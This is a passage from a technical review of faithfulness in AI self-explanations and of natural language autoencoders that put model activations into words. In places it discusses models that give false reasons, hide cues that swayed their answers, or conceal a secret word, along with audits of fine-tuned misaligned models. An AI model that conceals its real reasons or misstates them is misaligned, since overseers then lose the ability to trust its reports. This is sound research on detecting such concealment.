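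The adjustment made a large difference. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator was right 92.3% of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1% of the time with human ones, but the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 and the human ones had an LAS of 14.7. Explanations from another model, which wrote one for every option before choosing an answer, had an LAS of 10.3.

LAS removes only part of the problem, however. In the leaking group, the simulator can still read the answer from the explanation, and averaging only limits that group to half of the score. T5 is also an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers did the simulator's task on 600 examples, their judgements correlated with T5's at 0.53 on whether an explanation leaked the answer and at 0.29 on whether it helped. T5 missed many leaks that the researchers noticed.

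The team also tried training models to write better explanations. The training rewarded explanations that helped the simulator when it had the question, and penalised those that gave away the answer on their own. In one case this cut leakage from 86% to 75%. But the more stable training method produced four changes in LAS, only one of which was statistically significant.

### Predicting answers to new questions

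Another way to deal with leakage is to have the reader predict the model's answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compares such expectations with the model's actual answers, and calls the property it measures counterfactual simulatability. In one of its examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

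This version is harder to pass by leakage because the reader already knows the original answer, so an explanation that restates it adds nothing. The explanation helps only if it contains something that applies to the new question, such as a rule or a fact. Many changed questions have the same answer as the original, so a reader can still do well by repeating it. But a reader without the explanation can do that too, so subtracting that reader's score removes the advantage.

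Chen and colleagues score explanations in two ways. Let $C^*$ be the set of changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer. Precision is the share of these on which the reader's inference $h(x')$ matches the model's answer $o_{x'}$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x')=o_{x'}\big]$$

Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in $C^*$. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it settles a wider range of questions.

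Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that need several facts. Language models wrote the changed questions, and people inferred the answers. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4, and it differed little whether the model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards. When the researchers forced a model to defend an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. Precision had almost no correlation with generality or with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01 for plausibility, although different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to improve precision.

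A precision of 80% is only 30 points above what random guessing would give on yes/no questions. The study also had no comparison group of readers without explanations, so although it shows that the explanations often misled people, it doesn't show how much they helped.

### Results for newer models

Mayne and colleagues added that comparison and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes/no judgements about cases such as patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Most of the changed cases came from the same real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answers. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with an NSG between 11% and 37%.

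Some of the shortfall is due to randomness in the models' answers. A reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached 78%, compared with 36% using its explanations. But some explanations were plainly false. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it avoids taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Depending on the model, 5 to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction.

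Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as Claude 4.5 or Gemma 3. The average NSG for each family fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The researchers see this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, because it occurred even when the other model was stronger. But about nine-tenths of the gain came from information that another model could supply.

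Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in reading comprehension, where the changed question is another question about the same passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning improved the reader's accuracy in predicting answers by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer added at most 4.5. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the reader was predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 when it was predicting other models. In one case, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included a note that the passage never mentions that office. The reasoning helped because it contained a fact about the passage, which is close to leakage.

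How much an explanation helps also depends on who reads it. In an earlier study of yes/no questions, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), explanations raised prediction accuracy by an average of about 30 points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one. For 28 human volunteers, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The study was small, but it is a reason not to assume that what helps a language model also helps people.

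Language models may also make poor readers because they can solve the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Readers who saw only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they shared many of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

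One remedy is to replace the class names with codes such as "Class 1", but this brings leakage back. Poché and colleagues created an explanation that only reveals which class each code stands for, and it scored higher than every real method they tested. They recommend including it as a baseline and using more cases where the classifier is wrong.

### Training models to pass

Several groups now use the test as a training signal. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) adds a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A simulator reads the model's reasoning and predicts what the model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly, and is then trained on the new version. This discourages the model from hiding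 that it followed a cue, but not from following cues.

With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on SNLI, before training the simulator caught 12% of the answers that the cue had changed. After training it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The results were much weaker on general changed questions. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the model's answer differed from the simulator's own, so that the simulator had to rely on the reasoning. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because the reasoning improved. Training on one kind of question didn't help with the other, and training did little for cues that argue against an answer.

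Instead of using a simulator, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, insert a word or phrase into a question and reward the model for mentioning it if and only if it changed the answer. For example, if adding "secretly" to a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report switches the model's answer from kindness to taking credit, the explanation should mention "secretly". Training raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a dataset not used in training. Models that had learned only to predict which insertions would change their answers still failed to mention them in their explanations, so a model can have the relevant information without including it in its explanation.

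In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to describe which requests it refuses. Training raised its NSG from −0.09 to 0.81. When another model used the descriptions to write requests that Llama should refuse, Llama refused 92% of them, up from 36%. Without safeguards, training tended to produce rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any behaviour and so predict very little. The researchers also tried the reverse, training the model's behaviour to fit its stated rules. This cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but the NSG fell to −0.29.

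Training for other purposes can also affect the score. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* compares five ways of training models to reason more briefly. All five lowered the NSG of Qwen3-4B, from 33% to between 23% and 29%. Results for the larger Qwen3-8B were mixed.

### False reasons that predict well

A reader can correctly predict a model's output from a reason the model never used. *How do I fool you?* (2019) illustrates this with a classifier that relies on race and gender. Its explanation instead cites earlier jail terms and missed court dates. These correlate with race and gender, so the explanation can still closely match the classifier's output.

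Suppose a classifier decides by race alone, and jail records point to the same decision in 85% of cases. The explanation that it uses jail records is false in every case, but a reader who believes it will predict 85% of the decisions correctly. If a reader without the explanation predicts 50% correctly, the NSG is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7, which is higher than for any of the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested.

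Only cases in which race and jail record point to different decisions can expose the error, so the choice of test cases matters as much here as it does for neuron labels. Changed cases from real data are realistic, but they include such exceptions only as often as the data does. Inserting a cue, as Hase and Potts do, separates its influence from that of everything else in the question, but only works for influences the researchers thought to test.

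An explanation can also predict well while leaving something out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that written reasoning may be detailed enough for a reader to reproduce the model's answer and still not mention a cue that influenced it. The paper treats this as incompleteness rather than as giving a false reason. But someone checking whether a user's opinion swayed the model needs to know about that cue. These tests also mostly cover models with no clear motive to hide their reasons. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether good scores on such models would carry over to a model that was trying to conceal its reasons.

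## How is a text description trained to rebuild the activation it describes?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains a model's activations, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes about its own reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently proposed a similar system, called a Consistency Lens, in 2023.

### Three copies of one model

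Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short account for general readers, describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) as three copies of the same language model. One copy, the target model, stays frozen and supplies the activations. The other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor. All the activations come from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the target model. The researchers scale each activation to length 1 before the verbalizer runs, which removes any information in its length, so an NLA describes only the activation's direction.

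A language model normally starts by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each input token. The verbalizer has a fixed prompt containing one placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant α. The verbalizer then generates an explanation a few short passages long, sampling one token at a time from its predicted probabilities.

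The choice of α matters. The model has never received an activation from a deep layer as an embedding, and its early layers could distort the vector before it reaches layers that can use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large α prevents this, though they haven't studied the mechanism carefully. To choose α, they trained verbalizers at several scales, once with the correct description for each activation and once with descriptions assigned at random. They kept the scale with the largest gap in final loss between the two, because correct descriptions are easier to learn only if information about the activation gets through. Making the vector longer than about 75% of the activations at that layer also works reasonably well.

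The reconstructor needs only as many layers as the target model used to produce the activation, so the researchers cut off the rest. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, kitft, in *NLA Models*, lists a verbalizer with 27 billion parameters for Google's Gemma-3-27B and a reconstructor with 19 billion. The explanation goes into another fixed prompt, which presents it as a text to be summarised. The researchers run the shortened model on this prompt, take its activation $a$ at the last token, and compute the reconstruction as

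$$\hat h = Wa + b$$

This step is called an affine map, and training sets its matrix $W$ and vector $b$. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is necessary because the activation $a$ is the state of a model that has just processed a fixed prompt containing a description, not the state the NLA has to rebuild. The map helps convert the first state into the second.

### The warm start

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried training plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer had not been trained on activations as input and produced nonsense. In some of these early runs, the text became garbled even as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose.

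They therefore begin with a warm start, which is supervised training on example descriptions. They cut snippets of text at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. They then give Claude Opus 4.5 the snippet, but not the activation, and ask it to describe the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The features must be in order of importance, and the last must describe the very end of the snippet. For a passage of Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's description begins with the need to complete the dynasty's name and also mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle. The verbalizer learns to produce the description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

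The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. It also sets the style of the explanations, which are still short passages with topic headings at the end of training. But Claude's descriptions are guesses about what a model might be processing, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases. To limit the biases, they used mostly ordinary text rather than chats, so that Claude would not speculate about an AI assistant's thoughts. They did not study the biases carefully.

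### One step of training

After the warm start, the two models train together to make the average squared error as small as possible. This stage needs only activations, with no example descriptions. Each step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of activations from the target model.
2. For each activation $h$, sample a group of explanations $z_1,\dots,z_G$ from the verbalizer.
3. Run the reconstructor on each explanation and compute the error $e_i=\|h-\hat h_i\|^2$.
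4. Update both models, using the same explanations and errors.

The reconstructor is updated by ordinary regression, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as the correct outputs. One gradient step adjusts its weights to reduce the error. This lets the reconstructor adapt as the verbalizer's text becomes less like Claude's summaries.

The verbalizer can't learn in the same way. A gradient measures how the error responds to a tiny change in the weights, but the verbalizer affects the error only through the words it samples, and a word can't change by a tiny amount. The researchers use reinforcement learning instead, which needs only a score for each finished explanation. For the open models, they use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares explanations of the same activation. With the reward $r_i=-e_i$, the advantage of explanation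 $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes explanations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four explanations of the same activation have errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean reward is −0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Comparing explanations within a group corrects for some activations being harder to rebuild than others. However, all the tokens in an explanation share one advantage, so a false statement in the best explanation becomes more probable along with the rest of it.

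If the verbalizer happened on some strange wording that helped the reconstructor, both updates would reinforce it. The penalty for drifting away from the starting point guards against this. In their replication on Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compare the current verbalizer $V$ with the version $V_0$ from the start of the run. The verbalizer's training then maximises

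$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[r(h,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(V(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,V_0(\cdot\mid h)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(V(z\mid h)/V_0(z\mid h)\big)$ over the explanations that the current verbalizer produces. It is large when the verbalizer often writes text that the starting version would almost never write. Bazzani and Mossing set β to 0.01. The penalty discourages unusual wording but doesn't rule it out, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough training would probably still lead to a private code. They have not seen this in their runs, where paraphrasing the explanations lowered the FVE only slightly.

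A verbalizer could also score well by copying the input, because a reconstructor built from the target model's own layers could turn that text back into nearly the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent full copying by keeping explanations under 500 tokens and taking activations from longer texts, though some explanations still quote whole sentences.

A length limit may not be enough, because even a short quotation can be enough to rebuild much of the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained one NLA on activations from 12 consecutive positions and found that its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for their ordinary NLA. They then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, while the NLA reached about 0.8.

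Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also included a logarithm of the error in their reward because a few of Gemma-3-27B's activations are far longer than the rest and produced very large errors. Scaling every activation to length 1 has since solved that problem. In informal tests, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave noticeably better-written explanations at the same FVE.

### Scores and costs

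For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the FVE rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, reaching 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. Each doubling of the number of steps therefore added about the same amount. For example, if going from 250 to 500 steps adds 0.04, the next 0.04 takes another 500 steps, and the one after that takes 1,000.

On Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. Others have since obtained similar scores. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports that the FVE rose from 0.53 and levelled off at around 0.78 after 800 steps. Bazzani and Mossing trained for 500 steps, each with 256 activations and eight explanations per activation, so their verbalizer wrote about a million explanations.

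A trained NLA also takes a lot of compute to use. The Claude versions generate about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The versions they released for open models generate shorter explanations of about 130 tokens.

In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million explanations to find out which token positions are worth explaining. They trained a simple model to rank positions using the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the reply. They counted a search as successful if it found an explanation about the threat an auditor was looking for, such as an attempt to hijack the model with hidden instructions. On three of four datasets, explaining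 only the top-ranked 5% of positions achieved about 96% of the success rate of explaining every position.

### Do explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves?

The training rewards only reconstruction, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed separate evidence that the explanations improve. They built five evaluations around facts they expected the activations to encode and checked whether the explanations revealed them. Bazzani and Mossing describe one, in which the target model sees about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a black square. The square always marks the right answer in some transcripts and always marks a wrong one in others, and the explanations should reveal which.

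Scores on the evaluations rose along with the FVE for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On the Classification evaluation, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%, so most of that ability was present before the reinforcement learning began. FVE is also a poor guide for comparing NLAs of different models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it performed best on four of the five evaluations.

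Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five evaluations. Bazzani and Mossing therefore chose facts that the target model can't easily report from the text: the age group of a blog's author, the period a book dates from, and the native language of someone writing in English. They put each question to Qwen3-8B in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its activations than from the text itself. This is better evidence that the explanations bring out information that a model has but doesn't report.

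Longer training made the explanations better at some tasks and worse at others. Every evaluation that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved dramatically in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, and the explanations got better at naming a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. But they got worse at indicating a book's period and at mentioning a plausible method for the maths problem the model was solving. The researchers suggest that training replaces information that helps reconstruction only a little with information that helps it more, even when the replaced information would be more useful to an auditor.

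Two scores hardly changed after the first 100 steps, one for the age of a blog's author and the other for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Better training may not help, since the activations may contain little information about either.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the explanations with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same activations. They generally found strong agreement, but it was hard to measure precisely because features capture broad concepts and explanations often make more specific claims. For example, a feature for Korean history would fit an explanation that named the wrong Korean king.

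In an informal test on Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*) gave a verbalizer the direction of a single feature in place of an activation, and it sometimes produced a sensible label. When they gave the reconstructor a feature's existing label, the resulting vector almost never pointed in that feature's direction. The reconstructor had been trained on longer descriptions of whole activations, so it may not work on English text in general.

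Writing quality fell steadily during training, as the Anthropic team expected, because the reward does not depend on it. The explanations also contained false statements about the text at a substantial and roughly constant rate.

### Chalnev's version

Chalnev's independent system is smaller and uses Qwen3-8B. It adds the activation to the verbalizer's internal state at layer 1 instead of replacing an embedding. Its reconstructor takes a weighted average over all the tokens of the description, while Anthropic's uses only the last token of the prompt. The warm start used about 50,000 examples, some of which were questions about activations with known answers, while others asked the verbalizer to predict the tokens around the activation. Training then continued with 4,000 steps of GRPO, using four descriptions per activation, cosine similarity as the reward, and a KL penalty against the original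 Qwen3-8B.

The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original activations. Chalnev also tested whether each reconstruction could be matched to its original among 1,000 activations. The original was the nearest match 95.7% of the time and among the five nearest 99.1% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Denamganaï cites it as the earliest evidence that training on reconstruction can produce text that identifies an activation without describing it. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information ($2^{10}=1{,}024$), and a paragraph can carry far more than that while leaving out most of what the activation encodes.

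The descriptions often matched the situation but got the details wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

To measure what the descriptions lost, Chalnev compared them with linear probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from an activation. For the descriptions, GPT-5 read each one and answered the same yes/no question. These are the results for activations at the last token:

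| Property | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probes outperformed the descriptions every time, which is partly to be expected because each probe was trained on its own question, while one short description had to serve for any question. The descriptions did reasonably well on topic and tense but no better than chance on language. Chalnev suspected that this was because the system had been trained only on English, and a version trained on several languages reached 78.5%.

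An arithmetic test points more clearly to a fault in the descriptions. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and took the activation at the final space. The descriptions contained one-digit answers 46% of the time, but never contained two- or three-digit answers. The verbalizer mostly produced numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the answer was. To check whether the activation contained the answer, Chalnev trained a probe on the two-digit cases. The probe identified the first digit every time, while the descriptions included that digit only 52% of the time. At least part of the answer was therefore in the activation, but training on reconstruction had not led the verbalizer to include it in the description.

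Chalnev argues that the reward favours guessing the surrounding text, since similar text puts the reconstructor in a similar state. On this view the warm start matters a great deal, because the reconstructor learns from whatever the verbalizer writes at first, and training then reinforces it, whether it describes the activation or guesses the text. Anthropic's warm start uses descriptions of what a model would need for its next prediction, which may be one reason its NLAs produce more useful text. But the two projects also differ in scale, so the effect of the warm start is unclear.

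### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. Researchers at Anthropic trained such oracles on questions with known answers. For example, they instructed a target model to act like a pirate, recorded its activations, and trained the oracle to answer questions about how the target model would behave. They also turned seven classification datasets into yes/no questions, such as whether a text is positive. A third task was to predict the text before or after the token that the activation came from, which needs no human labels because the answer is in the text itself.

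Oracles can be useful for questions well beyond those they were trained on. In one test, the researchers used a model that had learned to play Taboo, a game of giving hints about a secret word without saying it. They gave the oracle this model's activations and asked it for the word, though it had trained only on activations from the original model, before it learned the game. On three of four auditing tasks like this, oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods.

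A researcher can ask an oracle directly about a property that an NLA might not mention, but the question also gives the oracle a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA's unprompted description of a user as Russian is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether the user is Russian, since the oracle could be giving a plausible guess. The oracles they trained were also sensitive to wording, and rephrasing a question shifted scores by as much as 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable.

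Both methods can also produce conclusions that the target model does not represent. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might infer this from those facts and report it as something the model represents. An NLA's verbalizer is equally capable of such inferences. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are simpler, so they have less capacity to add them.

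If reconstruction teaches a general ability to interpret activations, a verbalizer should be a good starting point for an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by training verbalizers from four stages of NLA training to answer questions. All four did better than a version of Opus 4.6 that had no earlier training on activations, but the reconstruction stage had no consistent benefit. The verbalizer from the end of the warm start sometimes beat those that had gone on to reinforcement learning. Models that had first learned to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation often did about as well as the verbalizers and took less compute to train.

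### Fine-tuned models and differences between activations

Auditors often want to know what fine-tuning, a further round of training, has changed in a model. NLAs would be more practical for this if they worked on fine-tuned versions of their target models and could describe the difference between an old activation and a new one. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested both abilities in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models.

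The researchers first checked whether a verbalizer gives sensible results for sums and differences of activations. They used word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and gave the result to the verbalizer. Over about 30,000 such combinations, the explanations named the expected fourth word 80 to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never named the subtracted word. The verbalizer might just have associated "woman" with "queen", so the researchers also looked at cases where the third word's activation alone never produced the fourth word. In those cases, the combined activation still produced it 77 to 82% of the time.

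The researchers tested whether the NLAs transfer to fine-tuned models, including 20 Taboo versions of each original, by measuring how well the NLAs reconstruct those models' activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the FVE was 0.08 to 0.12 higher on the Taboo versions than on the original. For the two Gemma models, it rose slightly on neutral prompts and did not change significantly on prompts about the secret word. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word. The original NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version with far more additional training. The calculation always used the original model's variance as its baseline, so the higher scores may mean only that the fine-tuned activations were easier to rebuild, not that an NLA works better on a model it wasn't trained on.

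A good FVE also doesn't show whether the explanations reflect what the fine-tuning changed. Torrielli and colleagues tested this more directly by using the same four NLAs on Taboo models whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". At positions where the three versions of a model had received identical text containing none of these words, the right secret word appeared in 12 to 25% of explanations, and one of the other words appeared in at most 2.8%. Because the text was identical, the differences between the explanations must have come from the activations.

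Blasi Núñez and colleagues then subtracted the original model's activations from those of each Taboo model and verbalized the differences. The explanations revealed most of the secret words, even though the prompts were all neutral. The positions that worked best usually came before the user's message, where the model had processed only fixed instructions and formatting. Some of the successes are weak evidence, because "book", and to a lesser extent "song", also appeared often in explanations for models with other secret words.

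Broader changes were harder to find. The team tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. An AI agent tried to work out the training topic from the explanations, and the researchers graded its answers from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with NLAs, 3.18 with activation oracles and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several other techniques. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The NLA explanations usually opened with a remark about genre, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned finance or medicine only in passing. The agent took these recurring remarks as the main finding. The format probably comes from the warm start, because the prompt for Claude's descriptions suggests including genre.

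Differences may also be unlike the inputs a verbalizer was trained on, since they lack the component that all of a model's activations share. The researchers therefore trained two NLAs further on differences and word analogies, with a bonus for explanations that named the correct word. On seven Taboo versions of Qwen2.5-7B held out of training, the share of explanations naming the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The bonus also requires researchers to know the right answer during training, and avoiding that requirement is one of the main attractions of reconstruction.

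## What does a high reconstruction score guarantee?

If a reconstructor scores well on activations outside its training data, the explanations must carry information about those activations. The reconstructor has only the explanation and what it learned in training, which is the same for every activation. Without the explanation it could do no better than guess the mean, so any improvement on the mean comes from the explanation. The activations have to be new because a reconstructor could memorise its training examples and then need only a few words to pick out the right one.

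### How much information

The mutual information $I(H;Z)$ between an activation $H$ and its explanation $Z$ is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The reconstruction $\hat H$ depends on the activation only through the explanation, so it can't contain more information about the activation than the explanation does. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(H;Z)\ge I(H;\hat H)$.

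The next step uses the rate-distortion function $R(D)$, which comes from the theory of lossy compression. It is the smallest mutual information between original and copy that any system can have if its average squared error is at most $D$. Gastpar and Sula (2024), in *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems*, define it for a single number, and the definition for a vector has the same form:

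$$R(D)=\inf_{p(\hat h\mid h)\,:\;\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat h\|^2\le D} I(H;\hat H)$$

A verbalizer and a reconstructor together are one such system. If their average error on new activations is $D$, then

$$I(H;Z)\;\ge\; I(H;\hat H)\;\ge\; R(D)$$

$R(D)$ is positive whenever the error is smaller than the variance, so any FVE above 0 guarantees some information.

The amount is easiest to calculate if every dimension follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with the same variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the others. In that case $R(D)$ is $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/D)$ bits per dimension, where $D$ is the error in that dimension. Since $D/\sigma^2$ is 1 − FVE,

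$$\text{bits per dimension}=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-\text{FVE}}$$

An FVE of 0.7 then requires about 0.87 bits per dimension, 0.75 requires 1 bit, and 0.9 requires 1.66.

Real activations can't be like this. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that Anthropic's released NLAs have an FVE of 0.75 to 0.80. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so at 1 bit per dimension an explanation would need at least 3,584 bits. But the NLA's explanations for this model have only about 130 tokens, from a vocabulary of roughly 150,000. Each token can carry at most $\log_2 150{,}000$, or about 17.2 bits, so an explanation can carry at most about 2,240 bits, and fluent English carries far fewer.

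The calculation fails partly because variance is spread unevenly over an activation's directions. Suppose 100 of the 3,584 directions share 80% of the variance equally, and the other 3,484 share the remaining 20%. An FVE of 0.7 allows an error of 30% of the variance. The shortest description omits the 3,484 low-variance directions, which adds 20 points of error, and spreads the other 10 points evenly over the 100 high-variance directions. Each of those 100 has 0.8% of the variance and an error of 0.1%, so it needs $\tfrac12\log_2 8$, or 1.5 bits. The total is 150 bits, compared with about 3,100 if all the directions varied equally. This way of allocating bits is called reverse water-filling.

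Real data also rarely follow a Gaussian distribution. If activations could take only two values, one bit would be enough for a perfect copy. Gastpar and Sula show that, for a given variance, Gaussian data need the most bits to reach a given score. The Gaussian formula is therefore an upper limit on how much information a score can guarantee, although the text may carry more.

Tohfa and McQuinn (2026) measured both effects on astronomical data in *Two bits about lossy compression*. For maps of how gravity distorts the light from distant galaxies, preserving 99% of the variance would take 3.3 bits per pixel if every component of the map received the same number of bits. It took 0.97 when components with little variance received few bits or none. Across several kinds of data, a neural network that also used non-Gaussian patterns needed 9 to 27% fewer bits than the best Gaussian method.

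Calculating $R(D)$ for real activations would require knowing their full distribution over thousands of dimensions. So in practice, a high FVE guarantees that the text carries information, but the number of bits is unknown.

A low score, on the other hand, doesn't show that the text is uninformative. The reconstructor may be weak, or the information may be of a kind that squared error can't reward. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of them, which is exactly one bit of information. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor still has no better guess than before. If all vectors have length 1, the lowest possible error given an explanation $z$ is

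$$2-2\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[H\mid z]\big\|$$

The error depends only on the mean of the activations that fit the explanation. Here it is 2 with or without the word "horizontal".

### Which information

Squared error weights information by variance, which may have little to do with how much the information matters to an auditor. In the example with 100 large directions, the best possible description at an FVE of 0.7 leaves out all the small ones, each of which has about 0.006% of the variance. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested lay along one of these small directions, an explanation could omit it with almost no effect on the score, even if the suspicion changed the model's whole reply. As the allowed error grows, the best description includes fewer directions. According to *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024), at the highest useful error levels only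 the directions with the largest variance receive any bits.

A high score also guarantees good reconstruction only on average across activations. Suppose an NLA has an FVE of 0.75, and its explanations then become useless for 1% of activations, so the reconstructor can only guess the mean for them. If those activations are otherwise typical, the FVE falls by less than 0.01. Yet they may be the ones that matter to an auditor looking for rare behaviour.

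### Information for whom?

Mutual information doesn't depend on whether a reader can extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader who can't decrypt them learns almost nothing.

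Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of predictive models, which represents what a particular reader is able to do. Let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that a model $f$ gives to $y$ after reading $x$, and let $f[\varnothing](y)$ be the probability it gives without reading anything. The usable information from $x$ to $y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

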